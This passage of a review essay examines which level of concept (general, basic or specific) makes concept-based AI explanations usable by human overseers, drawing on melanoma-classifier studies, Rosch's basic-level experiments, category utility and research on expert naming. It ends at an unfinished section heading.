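# Which level of concept makes machine explanations usable by human overseers

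## What it means to explain a decision in concepts

A concept-based explanation accounts for an AI system's decision by naming the concepts the system used, instead of pixels, words or raw numbers. For example, a classifier that examines close-up photographs of skin lesions might flag one as a possible melanoma, a type of skin cancer. The explanation could be "abnormal spot", "irregular border" or "atypical pigment network", which is a mesh of brown lines of uneven thickness or colour, visible through a magnifying instrument called a dermatoscope. A patient can understand "abnormal spot" but can do little with it beyond seeing a doctor. A general practitioner can look for an irregular border with the naked eye. A dermatologist can check the pigment network and dispute the system's description of it. All three explanations may be true of the same image, so the system's designer has to choose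 which one to use.

Explanations need not use concepts. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, list three alternatives: the input variables that mattered, similar training examples, and rules. Explanations in skin imaging have usually been pictures. The systematic review *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* found 26 papers on AI tools for skin cancer that explain their output, of which 17 used images as explanations and 8 used text built on concepts familiar to dermatologists. The picture is often a heatmap of the regions that most influenced the output. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, point out that such a map shows where the system responded but not what it responded to. If the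 map highlights the lower left of a lesion and the dermatologist finds a suspicious structure there, they will naturally assume that the system responded to that structure, but a ruler or a surgical pen mark in the same region could have caused the output just as well. The dermatologist would not have to guess if the explanation correctly named the concept the system had used.

A concept is a group of different things that a person or a model treats alike. Many concepts form a hierarchy in which every member of a lower group also belongs to the group above it. For example, every song sparrow is a bird, and every bird is an animal. The level of a concept, also called its granularity, is how general or specific it is within such a hierarchy. An overseer is a person who must judge whether to accept, correct or stop what an AI system does. The dermatologist is clearly an overseer. The patient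 is a marginal case because they can refuse a biopsy or ask for a second opinion but usually can't correct the classifier.

### Three meanings of granularity

Writers on explanation use "granularity" for at least three different things, and a finding about one of them need not hold for the others.

Here, "level" means how general or specific a concept is. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use the word this way in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* when they separate the question "Why husky?" from "Why dog?" (a saliency map is a heatmap of the sort just described). They point out that fur texture may set a husky apart from a shih-tzu but does not explain why an image shows a dog and not a cat. Their distinction concerns the level of the conclusion, while the choice between "abnormal spot" and "atypical pigment network" concerns the level of the reason. The two levels are connected but need not match,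 since a system could support a specific verdict like "melanoma" with only a general reason like "abnormal spot".

Granularity can also mean wholes versus parts. A wheel is part of a car, not a kind of car, so going from "car" to "wheel" narrows the focus without moving to a more specific kind. Parts can also be described more or less specifically. The list of melanoma signs that Chanda and colleagues compiled has a very specific entry for one part of a lesion, the border: "pseudopods or radial lines at the lesion margin", where pseudopods are finger-like projections. The opening example mixes these two meanings. An irregular border and an atypical pigment network are both kinds of abnormality, but the network is not a kind of irregular border. An experiment comparing the three phrases would therefore vary the level, the part of the lesion and the amount of training needed all at once, making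 it hard to tell which of them made the difference.

The number of concepts shown can also affect how usable an explanation is. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, by Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, gives the example of a scene classifier whose output "bedroom" is explained as a weighted sum of 37 concepts. In their study, 125 online participants worked with explanations of different lengths. Participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts present in an image when shown 8 concepts, but 56.8% when shown 32. Most wanted no more than 32. Dividing a general concept into specific ones makes the list longer, so a study that finds specific explanations hard to use may only be measuring the effect of length, not level.

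Two melanoma studies used much the same kind of vocabulary but showed clinicians different numbers of characteristics. In the 2024 study, clinicians saw every characteristic the system had predicted, including those it was unsure of. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) showed dermatologists only the characteristic the system was most confident about. They suspect the longer display had confused people.

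### Who chooses the vocabulary

In many systems, people choose the concepts beforehand. A concept activation vector is a tool for testing a trained model for such a concept. To test a melanoma classifier for the concept of an atypical pigment network, for example, researchers collect images that show one and images that do not, record the model's internal activity on both sets, and fit a linear boundary between the two sets of activity. The vector is the direction at right angles to this boundary. Researchers then calculate how the melanoma score changes when the internal activity moves slightly along the vector. If the score rises for most melanoma images, the concept counts towards that diagnosis. *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers using Concept Activation Vectors* (Lucieri, Malik and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to this kind of classifier.

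A concept bottleneck model first estimates whether each concept on a fixed list is present, then computes its decision from those estimates. The 2024 system of Chanda and colleagues works this way. Fourteen dermatologists annotated 3,611 images using a list of signs drawn up for the task, and the trained system infers melanoma when it detects at least two of the melanoma signs. One of these is "thick reticular or branched lines", which is roughly what many dermatologists would call an atypical pigment network. A doctor who sees no such lines can discount that sign and check whether at least two others remain. In the 2025 version, Chanda and colleagues gave the network separate outputs for the diagnosis and the signs so that it could learn from images without annotations. As a result, the diagnosis no longer has to follow from the signs the system reports.

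With either method, the vocabulary comes from whoever labelled the data or drew up the list. In medicine these tend to be specialists, and their labels are scarce. Another system from Lucieri's group used two public image collections in which only 1,023 lesions have concept labels, according to Chanda's team. For everyday images, the most common source is a collection with more than 1,190 labelled concepts, which mixes objects, parts, colours, scenes and textures. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two subsets of that collection. The explanation for the output "hockey arena" was "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with one subset, and "plaything" and "road" with the other. The level of an explanation can therefore depend on what somebody happened to label. The same researchers found that the labelled concepts are often harder for a network to learn than the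 classes they are meant to explain ("toilet" and "shower" were harder than "bathroom"), so it is doubtful that the classifier used them to reach its decision.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the model instead. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's internal activity as a few active features out of a large dictionary. Nobody lists the concepts in advance, but somebody has to name the features afterwards, and there are too many to name by hand. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, describe the usual procedure: a language model compares texts that activate a feature strongly with texts that do not and writes down what the first group shares, and researchers can then check how well that label predicts the feature's activity. Labels obtained in this way include "Byzantine Empire", "Can't answer" and "Two-digit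 numbers in the 10-20 range". Training settles what falls into the grouping, and the labelling model settles what to call it. Its label may sit at the wrong level, as when a feature for thick pigment lines ends up as "dark marks on skin". (Whether the features themselves have a stable level is a further problem.)

Peng's team concede that SAEs have done worse than simple methods at detecting concepts a researcher already has in mind, but they think the strength of SAEs is finding concepts that nobody specified. This could matter a good deal for the skin classifier, because a ruler in the picture isn't on any list of melanoma signs.

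Finally, a language model can explain in ordinary sentences why it flagged a lesion. The model chooses the vocabulary, influenced by its training and the wording of the request, and it can produce "abnormal spot" for the patient and then "atypical pigment network" for the dermatologist. Free text is far more flexible than a fixed list, but it also has the weakest connection to the computation, because nothing in the procedure guarantees that the concepts in the text played any part in the decision.

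### What an overseer has to do with an explanation

Whether an explanation is usable depends on what the overseer needs to do with it. An overseer may need to predict how the classifier will label the next mole from the reasons it gave for earlier cases. An overseer may also need to detect a wrong reason, sometimes behind a right answer. Teso and colleagues describe models that rely on watermarks that happen to accompany the correct label in the training images. Such models score well in training but fail once the watermark is gone, and standard evaluations do not easily expose them. In dermatology, the ruler in a photo of a mole can mislead a model in the same way. The overseer also has to decide whether to intervene, which could mean ordering a biopsy against the system's advice or taking the system out of use.

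Ramaswamy and colleagues cite earlier work in which people preferred concept-based explanations to heatmaps and examples because they resemble human reasoning. In their own study, however, participants who saw explanations with 8 concepts predicted the model's output correctly 64.8% of the time, compared with 60.0% for explanations made of example images. Both figures had a spread of more than 20 points, so the concepts gave very little advantage.

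The same gap appears in the 2024 melanoma study. Its 116 clinicians reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) of 72.3% when they saw only the system's diagnosis and 73.2% when they also saw its reasons, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the explanations raised their trust in the system by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. Measuring only trust would have made the explanations look like a clear success. When the system was wrong, clinicians agreed with it in 67.9% of cases with the explanations and 63% without. This difference could also be due to chance, but it gives no sign that the explanations helped them catch errors. The effect may also have depended on the clinicians' experience. Those who took part in scientific discussions of dermoscopy gained more from the explanations, while those who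 rarely practised it had the largest decline.

In the later study, accuracy among 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with the diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation added, and this time the difference was statistically significant. The gain is hard to attribute to the wording of the explanations, because Chanda and colleagues also used a more accurate classifier, gave participants fewer side tasks and displayed one reason instead of several. The dermatologists also saw each image first without the explanation and later with it, so part of the gain may come from seeing the image twice. The researchers consider that unlikely, because physicians are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. They also found no link between years of experience and benefit from the explanations.

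Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, describes the overseer's job in similar terms. It requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and halt the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. The article mentions "interpretation tools and methods" but does not prescribe concepts or a level of concept.

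These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. The National Law Review counts medical devices among those products, so the later date applies to a skin-lesion classifier sold as a medical device. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management.

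### Four answers

Designers who want overseers to manage these tasks can choose the level of concept in four main ways. They can explain everything in everyday concepts such as "chair" or "bird", the basic level at which most people name and recognise things first. They can fit the level to each overseer, so that a dermatologist reads "atypical pigment network" and a general practitioner reads "irregular border". They can match the level to the question, since "why melanoma and not a harmless mole?" needs more specific reasons than "why does this spot need a doctor?" Or they can keep the model's own concepts, including any that have no human word, and teach them to the overseers.

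## The case for everyday middle-level concepts

The simplest policy for a designer is to explain every decision using basic-level concepts. "Chair" is a basic concept, between what psychologists call the superordinate concept "furniture" and the subordinate concept "kitchen chair". Almost everyone already has basic concepts, so an explanation built from them should be easy to read and check. In medicine, a single vocabulary could then serve the patient, the general practitioner and the hospital manager who decides whether to keep the system.

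### What people know at each level

Most of the evidence goes back to Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, who reported twelve experiments. They began with nine taxonomies, or hierarchies of kinds, such as furniture, tools and birds. Each contained one superordinate concept, three concepts that they expected to be basic and six subordinate ones, which made 90 object names in all. They gave 200 students nine names each, all at the same level, and asked them to write down every attribute they could think of. Twenty students saw each name, and the researchers kept an attribute only if at least six of them had listed it. Seven judges then checked the lists, and the researchers added or removed an attribute only when all seven agreed. The corrected lists had these average lengths:

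| Taxonomy | Superordinate | Expected basic level | Subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instrument | 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 |
| Fruit | 3 | 8.3 | 9.5 |
| Tool | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Clothing | 2 | 8.3 | 9.7 |
| Furniture | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Vehicle | 1 | 11.7 | 16.8 |
| Tree | 10 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Fish | 8 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| Bird | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

In the first six rows, people know very little about the general concept and a good deal about the middle one. After the judges' corrections, the list of attributes for furniture was empty, while the list for chairs included legs, a seat, a back, arms and several others. "Kitchen chair" added nothing to that list, and "living room chair" added only that it is large and soft and has a cushion. Vehicles are a partial exception, since specific types such as sports cars and city buses had about five more attributes than cars and buses.

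The attributes also differ in kind between levels. Most of those listed for superordinate concepts were general functions, such as "fix things" for tools. Tversky and Hemenway, in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, found that the attributes which distinguish basic concepts are mainly parts, such as the legs and seat of a chair. An overseer can look for a part in a picture but usually has to infer a function.

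Rosch's team then tested whether the same level would stand out on a measure other than lists of attributes. They asked 200 volunteers to describe the muscle movements they make when using each object. The descriptions for furniture shared one movement, those for chairs, tables and lamps shared 11.7 on average, and those for subordinate concepts such as "kitchen chair" shared 12.3. For clothing, the figures were 2, 19.0 and 19.2.

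To avoid relying on words, the team also traced the outlines of objects from photographs, scaled them to the same size and laid one over another. In 15 of the 16 basic categories tested, two members (two shirts, say) overlapped more than a member did with other things from the same superordinate category (a shirt and a shoe). The team then merged pairs of outlines into average shapes and asked students what each one was. When both outlines came from the same basic category, students named it correctly for 25 of 32 drawings. When the outlines came from different basic categories, students identified the superordinate category no better than chance, unless they recognised one of the original objects. This suggests that superordinate categories such as furniture have no recognisable average shape.

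### Naming, recognising and finding things

When Rosch and colleagues had students freely name pictures of the objects, the students used the basic name 1,595 times out of 1,618. In one version of the picture packet, every picture had a close relative, so only a subordinate name would have told the two apart. Students still gave the basic name 530 times out of 540. They mostly knew the alternatives, since other students in a separate check made no errors with the superordinate names and hardly any with the subordinate names of man-made objects.

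The researchers measured recognition speed by saying a name aloud, showing a picture half a second later and timing how long 45 students took to confirm that the two matched. The students averaged 535 milliseconds for a basic name, 591 for a superordinate name and 659 for a subordinate one.

In the experiment closest to an overseer's work, eighty students looked at a card for a fifth of a second through a mask of coloured shapes and had to decide whether an object was on the left or the right. Without a hint, they were right 81% of the time. Hearing the object's basic name beforehand raised this to 90%, and hearing its subordinate name raised it to 88%. The superordinate name did not help (69%, which did not differ reliably from no hint). A name like "furniture" gives a viewer nothing in particular to look for. A dermatologist reading an explanation has a similar task, since they are given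 the name of a concept and must check whether the image contains it.

Basic concepts are also widely shared. Rosch's team showed three-year-olds three pictures and asked which two were the same kind of thing. The children were right 99% of the time when the matching pair was, for example, two cats, but only 55% of the time when it was a cat and a dog and the third picture was a vehicle. In American Sign Language, which had fewer fixed signs for concrete objects than English has words, informants knew a consistent sign for 90% of the basic concepts among man-made objects and fruit, compared with 33% of the superordinate concepts and 8% of the subordinate ones. An explanation built from basic concepts would need almost no training to read.

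This is strong evidence against explaining in very general terms, but much weaker evidence against using specific ones. In the tests of movement, averaged shape and detection, subordinate names did about as well as basic ones. Only naming and recognition speed clearly favoured the basic level, and the difference in speed was an eighth of a second, which hardly matters to a doctor deciding on a biopsy. Morris and Murphy (1990), in *Converging operations on a basic level in event taxonomies*, add that later experiments found this speed advantage only under particular conditions.

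The recognition test was also easier than checking an explanation, because wrong names always came from a different superordinate category. A student might hear "apple" and see a chair, but never had to notice that a "kitchen chair" was really a living room chair. A faulty explanation is more likely to contain a near miss like the second example, such as confusing a network of pigment lines with some other pattern of lines.

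Finally, Rosch and colleagues deliberately left out groups of parts, such as parts of the body. Explanations of a classifier's output are often about parts or properties, such as an irregular border, so results about kinds of chair apply to them only by analogy.

### Why "tree", "fish" and "bird" came out as basic

In the last three rows of the table, the basic level turned out to be "tree", "fish" and "bird", not "maple", "trout" and "sparrow" as the researchers had expected. Anthropologists, above all Brent Berlin, had argued that people see natural groups at the lower level, and that the first plant names in a language refer to it. But the corrected list for birds in general had 14 attributes, and moving down to sparrows, eagles and cardinals added only two. The three wider concepts were therefore comparable to "chair", and "maple" to "kitchen chair". The movement test gave the same result,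 as did the sign language study, where informants had signs for all three of the wider concepts but for only 22% of those one level down.

Rosch's team considered two explanations. The first was that the groups might be less distinct than the anthropologists thought, since some oaks resemble some maples when every North American variety is included. Berlin replied that people in a traditional community meet only the few varieties that grow near them, and the differences among those are clear. The second explanation, which the team thought more likely, was that students who lived in a city did not know what distinguishes the trees around them. In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch later gave only the second explanation.

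Not knowing the words cannot be the whole reason. When tested on subordinate names, students confused oaks with maples and made errors with all the fish, but they told the three birds apart perfectly, and "bird" was still their basic level. They could recognise a sparrow but had little to say about sparrows that wasn't true of birds generally.

This means that the basic level depends on what people know as well as on the things themselves, which weakens the hope for a single vocabulary. Rosch and colleagues claimed that the principle behind basic categories is universal, but they expected the categories to differ between cultures and individuals. They met a former aircraft mechanic who knew far more attributes of airplanes than the students did. A designer therefore cannot assume that the middle word in a hierarchy is the basic one for their users.

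### Why a middle level should win at all

Rosch gives two reasons why one level should stand out. First, people want categories to give them as much information as possible, which favours narrow categories, but they also want to ignore differences that don't matter to them, which favours wide ones. Second, attributes come in bundles. Animals with feathers usually have wings and animals with fur usually don't, so when a category matches a bundle, people can correctly guess many attributes of its members. The basic level should be the widest level at which categories still match the bundles.

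Turning this into a formula took some time. A small example helps, with only four kinds of animal (robin, sparrow, trout and bass), all equally common. The two birds share two attributes, wings and feathers, and the two fish share two others, fins and gills. Each species also has m attributes of its own, like the robin's red breast, and no attribute is common to all four.

Rosch and colleagues first proposed cue validity, which is the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has some attribute. For example, if every winged animal is a bird, and is equally likely to be a robin or a sparrow, then the cue validity of wings is 1 for "bird" and 0.5 for "robin". A category's cue validity is the sum of the cue validities of its attributes, and Rosch and colleagues expected this sum to be highest at the basic level.

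The psychologist Gregory Murphy objected in 1982 that cue validity can never favour the basic level over a wider one. An animal with wings is certainly an animal, so wings have a cue validity of 1 for "animal" as well. More generally, since all birds are animals, a thing with any given attribute is at least as likely to be an animal as to be a bird.

Rosch's team had anticipated Murphy's objection in a footnote six years earlier. They agreed that the widest category would always win if cue validity were a true probability, but they meant it as a psychological measure of how many cues a category's members share and how rarely those cues mislead. If only the attributes common to all members count, "animal" scores 0 in the example and "bird" scores 2. But "robin" scores 1 + m, because wings and feathers add half a point each, and its m own attributes add a full point each. It ties with "bird"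 when m is 1 and wins when m is 2. So on this reading the footnote answers Murphy's objection, but narrow categories need only a few attributes of their own to beat the middle level.

Category validity reverses the probability and measures how likely an attribute is given the category. It has the opposite fault, because the narrowest category always scores at least as well as the others. In the example, every robin has a red breast, but only half of the birds do.

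Gluck and Corter (1985), in *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories*, proposed a measure that avoids both problems, and Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, worked it out and tested it. They call it category utility. It starts from a person who has to guess whether an unseen thing has attribute f. Experiments on guessing suggest that people match probabilities: if 60% of newspapers have a picture on the cover, people guess "picture" about 60% of the time. Such a guess occurs with probability P(f) and is then correct with probability P(f), so the person correctly guesses that the attribute is present with probability P(f)². Once they learn that the thing belongs to category c, this becomes P(f|c)². The gain is the difference between the two. Corter and Gluck add up the gains over all attributes and multiply by P(c), the share of things that belong to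 the category, because a category that seldom applies seldom helps:

CU(c) = P(c) × [sum of P(f|c)² − sum of P(f)²]

In the example, each of the four shared attributes occurs in half the animals and each of the 4m species attributes in a quarter. The sum of P(f)² is therefore 4 × 0.25 + 4m × 0.0625, or 1 + 0.25m.

For "bird", wings and feathers are now certain and contribute 2. The attributes of robins and sparrows each have a probability of one half and contribute 2m × 0.25, or 0.5m, in total. The gain is 1 + 0.25m. Half of the animals are birds, so the category utility of "bird" is half the gain, or 0.5 + 0.125m.

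For "robin", wings and feathers again contribute 2 and the robin's own attributes contribute m. The gain is 1 + 0.75m, larger than the gain for "bird". But only a quarter of the animals are robins, so the category utility is 0.25 + 0.1875m. "Animal" scores 0 because it applies to every item and so adds no information.

When m is 1, the middle-level concept "bird" scores 0.625 and the species "robin" scores 0.4375. The two scores are equal when m is 4, and "robin" scores higher when m is larger. This would explain the result for living things if m is the number of special attributes a person knows about each species. "Robin" would then score higher for a birdwatcher who knows ten distinctive facts about robins, while "bird" would score higher for a student who knows only one.

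Corter and Gluck tested the measure on published attribute lists for fruit, furniture and musical instruments. All nine basic concepts scored higher than the concepts above and below them. But the superordinate concept covered everything under comparison, so it scored 0 by construction, like "animal" above. When they added a second, invented superordinate category to each comparison, the basic concept scored highest in only five of the nine cases. For fruit, "fruit" itself scored highest. They point out that their invented category had nothing in common with the real one, which probably made the superordinate concepts look more distinctive than they are.

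The four animals show how easily this can happen. Suppose the comparison also includes four kinds of tool with the same structure, and the members of each group all share two attributes that no member of the other group has. With m equal to 1, "animal" now scores 0.81 and "bird" only 0.72, even though the animals themselves have not changed. The best level depends on what else the person might be looking at, and a designer has to settle that before calculating any scores.

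Experiments with invented objects give the theory better support, because word length and childhood learning can't influence the result. In one that Corter and Gluck reanalysed, people learned three levels of names for drawings of fictitious tools. Category utility was 0.47 for the middle level and about 0.3 for the other two, and people were also fastest at the middle level (678 milliseconds, against 723 for the specific names and 879 for the general ones). In another, researchers designed three hierarchies to put the basic level at the top, in the middle and at the bottom, respectively. Category utility was highest at the intended level in two of them and tied for the highest in the third. The basic level can therefore be at the top or bottom of a hierarchy, but for everyday objects it tends to be in the middle because that is where their attributes cluster.

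The hypothesis behind category utility is still in use. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues, 2026) builds a model of human category learning on it. The model fits the results of three classic experiments as well as or better than older models do. However, these experiments concern how people sort new examples into categories they have just learned, not which level of category they prefer.

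For oversight, category utility has two shortcomings. It gives every attribute the same weight, so learning that a spot is brown counts as much as learning that it might be malignant. Corter and Gluck mention this limit and say that weights would be easy to add, but somebody would still have to choose them. The second shortcoming is harder to fix. Category utility measures how much a person learns from the name of an object they can't see, but the dermatologist can already see the lesion and needs to learn about the classifier. A concept that summarises lesions well may be a poor summary of what the classifier responds to.

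### The proposal for Basic Explainable AI

In *Research Agenda for Basic Explainable AI*, Lukyanenko, Castellanos and colleagues (2021) applied this psychology to AI systems. They argue that most explanation methods follow developers' intuitions, while the people who need explanations increasingly lack relevant expertise. European data protection law, for example, entitles customers to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. They propose using basic concepts when an explanation has to reach a mixed audience, because children learn these concepts early and adults use them without effort. They imagine that even a child could ask a driverless car why it did something.

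Their example is a system that advises a homeowner. In basic-level terms, it "recommends to sell the house because prices may increase next year". The version without such terms reads "valuation of real-estate is expected to soar". The first is easier to read, but the two also differ in content. The second leaves out the recommendation and replaces a possible price rise with an expected steep one. A fair test would keep the content the same and change only the level of the concepts.

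The proposal covers two ways of using basic concepts. A developer can build them into the model by grouping the training data, for instance by recording every species of bird as "bird". The model then has no finer concepts to explain, but it may predict less well. Or the developer can leave the model alone and translate its explanations afterwards, so that "merchandise manager" and "logistics manager" both become "manager". This keeps the model's accuracy, but the explanation hides a distinction that the model may have used. If the model treated the two kinds of manager differently, an overseer who reads "manager" in both cases will see an inconsistency that isn't there or miss a real one.

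Lukyanenko and colleagues acknowledge that basic concepts lose precision, as when "blue-footed booby" becomes "bird", and that it may be difficult to choose concepts for audiences from several cultures. They also expect the approach to work better for global explanations, which describe how a model behaves overall, than for local explanations, which account for a single decision. Basic concepts may be too simple for local explanations, which may need the field's terminology.

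That last limit is serious for oversight because a doctor who has to accept or reject the classifier's verdict on one particular mole needs a local explanation, and the researchers are least confident in their proposal for that use. It is much better suited to a manager who wants to know roughly what the system looks at. To get around the problem, the researchers suggest presenting explanations in layers, so that the overseer starts with basic concepts and can then ask for more detail.

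The paper is an agenda and reports no experiment. It cites earlier studies, several by the same researchers, in which basic-level concepts helped non-experts use databases and interfaces. Those studies make the proposal plausible but don't test it, because entering data is a different task from spotting a fault in a model's reasoning.

### Finding the basic level automatically

To follow the proposal, a designer has to know which concepts are basic, but running Rosch's experiments for every concept a large system might mention would be impractical. Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen (2020), in *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?*, therefore tried to predict the basic level from data. They took 518 concepts from the hand tool, edible fruit and musical instrument branches of WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings. Two of the researchers labelled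 each concept as basic or not.

Category utility was of little use here because such databases seldom record features such as a bird having wings. Instead, the researchers trained a classifier on easily collected clues, including a concept's depth in the hierarchy, the length of its dictionary definition, the length of its name, the number of meanings the name has and how often the name appears in books. Depth and frequency were the most informative overall.

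For the 453 concepts on which both labellers agreed, the classifier reached a median balanced accuracy of 0.84, where guessing would give 0.5. When Hollink and colleagues trained and tested it on fruit alone, it reached 0.95. To imitate the more realistic case of a subject with no labelled examples, they trained it on two branches and tested it on the third, and accuracy fell to between 0.62 and 0.69. One reason is that the branches are described differently. For instance, musical instruments have longer definitions. Dividing each structural clue, such as depth or definition length, by its average within the branch raised accuracy to between 0.68 and 0.84.

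A tool like this could help with labelling. If a language model names a feature inside another model "Granny Smith", a program could move up the hierarchy and show the overseer "apple". But the accuracy figures measure agreement with two researchers who know the theory well, not with measured reaction times or attribute lists. The two disagreed on 65 concepts. One considered "berry" basic, for example, while the other chose "strawberry" and "blackberry". The classifier did little better than chance on those concepts.

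The method also predicts one basic level for everybody. Hollink and colleagues deliberately set expertise aside, and they don't claim that the basic level is always the right choice (a library catalogue should be as specific as possible). Clues like word frequency describe English readers in general, so they can't show whether "pigment network" is an everyday concept in a particular clinic.

### Can danger or deception have a basic level?

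The evidence so far concerns chairs, apples and birds, but many of the judgements overseers make are about abstract matters, such as whether an action is dangerous or whether a system is deceiving its users. Rosch and colleagues restricted their claims to concrete objects and said the tests of shape and movement would not apply to concepts such as causality and democracy. The shape test would not apply to deception either, because deception has no outline.

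Morris and Murphy took a step in this direction by studying events. They note that other researchers had already extended the idea of a basic level to computer programming, scenes such as beaches, social situations and types of personality. Their own taxonomies included meals, shopping and, most relevantly, crime. "Murder" and "assault" were kinds of "crime", and "mugging" and "assault with a deadly weapon" were kinds of "assault".

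First, 35 students listed the actions that make up each event. After judges corrected the lists, they averaged 4.6 actions for general events, 11.9 for middle-level events and 12.3 for specific ones. Furniture and chairs show the same pattern. In a second test, students saw the name of an event and then a single action, such as screaming during the scary parts, and decided whether the action belonged to the event. They took 1,281 milliseconds at the middle level and 1,481 at the general level. Their time at the specific level, 1,305 milliseconds, was not reliably different from the middle-level time.

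Other results were less clear. When students rated how similar events were, the general categories were more distinct from one another than the middle ones, the reverse of earlier findings for objects. When students read short stories and named the events in them, they used a middle-level name in 350 of 576 cases, a much smaller majority than for pictures of objects. When only a specific name would tell the stories apart, they used specific names almost as often as middle-level ones (130 times against 140). Morris and Murphy conclude that events do have a basic level, but that it is less sharp and less stable than the one for objects.

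Overseers reach abstract verdicts through concrete evidence, so an advocate of everyday concepts could reasonably argue that an explanation can name that evidence at the basic level and leave the verdict to the overseer. "The system behaved dangerously" gives overseers little to check, whereas they can look up "the system deleted the backup" in a log.

This works less well for deception. Deleting a file is the same event whatever the reason, but a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. Morris and Murphy used lists of actions to find their basic level, and no list of outward actions can establish what a speaker knows. Even for crime, where the actions are fairly visible, students agreed on only 5 actions for murder and assault, the shortest list of any middle-level events in the study. Experiments on breakfast and bus travel are weak evidence that "lying" is the everyday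 middle term between "misconduct" and "lying about test results", though it may well be.

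## The case for fitting concepts to each overseer

The former aircraft mechanic whom Rosch's team met would learn little from an explanation that stopped at "airplane", and a passenger might learn little from a much more specific one. A designer could therefore write for each overseer at the level they already use, rather than look for one level that suits everybody.

### Dog experts and bird experts

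The psychological basis for this policy is the expert shift, the finding that experts use subordinate concepts in their own field as readily as basic ones. In *Object Categories and Expertise*, Tanaka and Taylor (1991) recruited 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts through local clubs, all with at least ten years of experience. Nobody was an expert in both fields, so each group could serve as novices in the other's field. This comparison rules out the possibility that experts simply have more to say or react faster than other people.

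In the first experiment, participants had two minutes per name to list the attributes of "animal", "dog", "bird", four breeds of dog and four kinds of bird. The researchers counted each attribute only at the most general level where the person had listed it. If someone wrote "has wings" for both "bird" and "robin", it counted only for "bird". Judges then picked out the behaviours (such as barking), the parts (such as ears) and the dimensions (colour and size). Adding up the averages for these three types gives the following totals:

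| Group and subject | New attributes at the basic level | New attributes per breed or kind |
|---|---|---|
| Bird experts on birds | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Dog experts on birds | 8.2 | 5.9 |
| Dog experts on dogs | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| Bird experts on dogs | 8.8 | 5.6 |

The experts listed no more about birds or dogs in general than the novices did. Their extra knowledge was about particular kinds, which would raise the category utility of "robin" above that of "bird". About three-quarters of the attributes a person listed for one kind did not appear in their lists for the other three, so most of this knowledge could help tell the kinds apart.

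However, the two groups of experts had learned different things. Bird experts listed 5.1 behaviours for each kind of bird, such as where it lives or how it feeds, and novices listed 3.2. Dog experts hardly differed from novices on behaviour but knew more about the parts of each breed. This matters for explanations because some of the concepts an expert relies on may have no counterpart in the model. For example, a classifier that works from a single photograph can't observe a bird feeding.

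In the second experiment, participants named pictures as quickly as they could. Four pictures showed birds, four showed dogs and 78 showed other things. Experts used a specific name such as "robin" 57% of the time in their own field and 21% of the time in the other, even though they nearly always knew the specific name in the other field when the researchers asked for it afterwards. The 57% is an average across two groups that differed widely, with bird experts using specific names for 74% of the birds and dog experts for only 40% of the dogs. Tanaka and Taylor attribute this difference to birdwatchers spending their time identifying species, while dog experts mostly train, groom and breed one or two breeds. Only one of the dog experts had worked directly with the breeds in the pictures.

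The third experiment measured how long people took to confirm that a picture matched a name:

| Group and subject | Specific name | Basic name | "Animal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog experts on dogs | 608 ms | 630 ms | 753 ms |
| Bird experts on birds | 635 ms | 616 ms | 704 ms |
| Dog experts on birds | 824 ms | 737 ms | 826 ms |
| Bird experts on dogs | 731 ms | 638 ms | 665 ms |

Outside their field, people needed about 90 milliseconds longer for a specific name than for a basic one. Within it, the difference disappeared.

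This was also a better model of checking an explanation than the test by Rosch and colleagues, because the wrong specific names were near misses, such as "crow" for a picture of a robin. People failed to reject such names 7% of the time in their own field and 11% in the other. The task was still fairly easy, since the researchers had chosen pairs that looked different and had shown everyone a list of the 16 animals beforehand.

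Tanaka and Taylor think that experts gain quick access to the lower level and keep the middle one, but do not acquire a second basic level. Dogs still share an overall shape and breeds still differ in detail, whoever is looking. If they are right, an explanation in basic concepts would not slow an expert down, but it would leave out details that the expert could have checked. A novice who reads a specific term knows too few attributes to check it against.

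The experiments tested only 31 people, many of them more than once, and used very common animals. Johnson and Mervis (1997) later compared people with different amounts of knowledge about songbirds and found that the shift grows with expertise, so there is no single point at which a novice becomes an expert. Expertise can also be very narrow, and fitting explanations to job titles would miss this. Tanaka and Taylor suggest that someone who owns a collie may think of collies at the specific level and of all other dogs as just dogs. Similarly, a dermatologist who mainly treats eczema might read a pigment network little better than a general practitioner does.

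### Experts who divide the same trees differently

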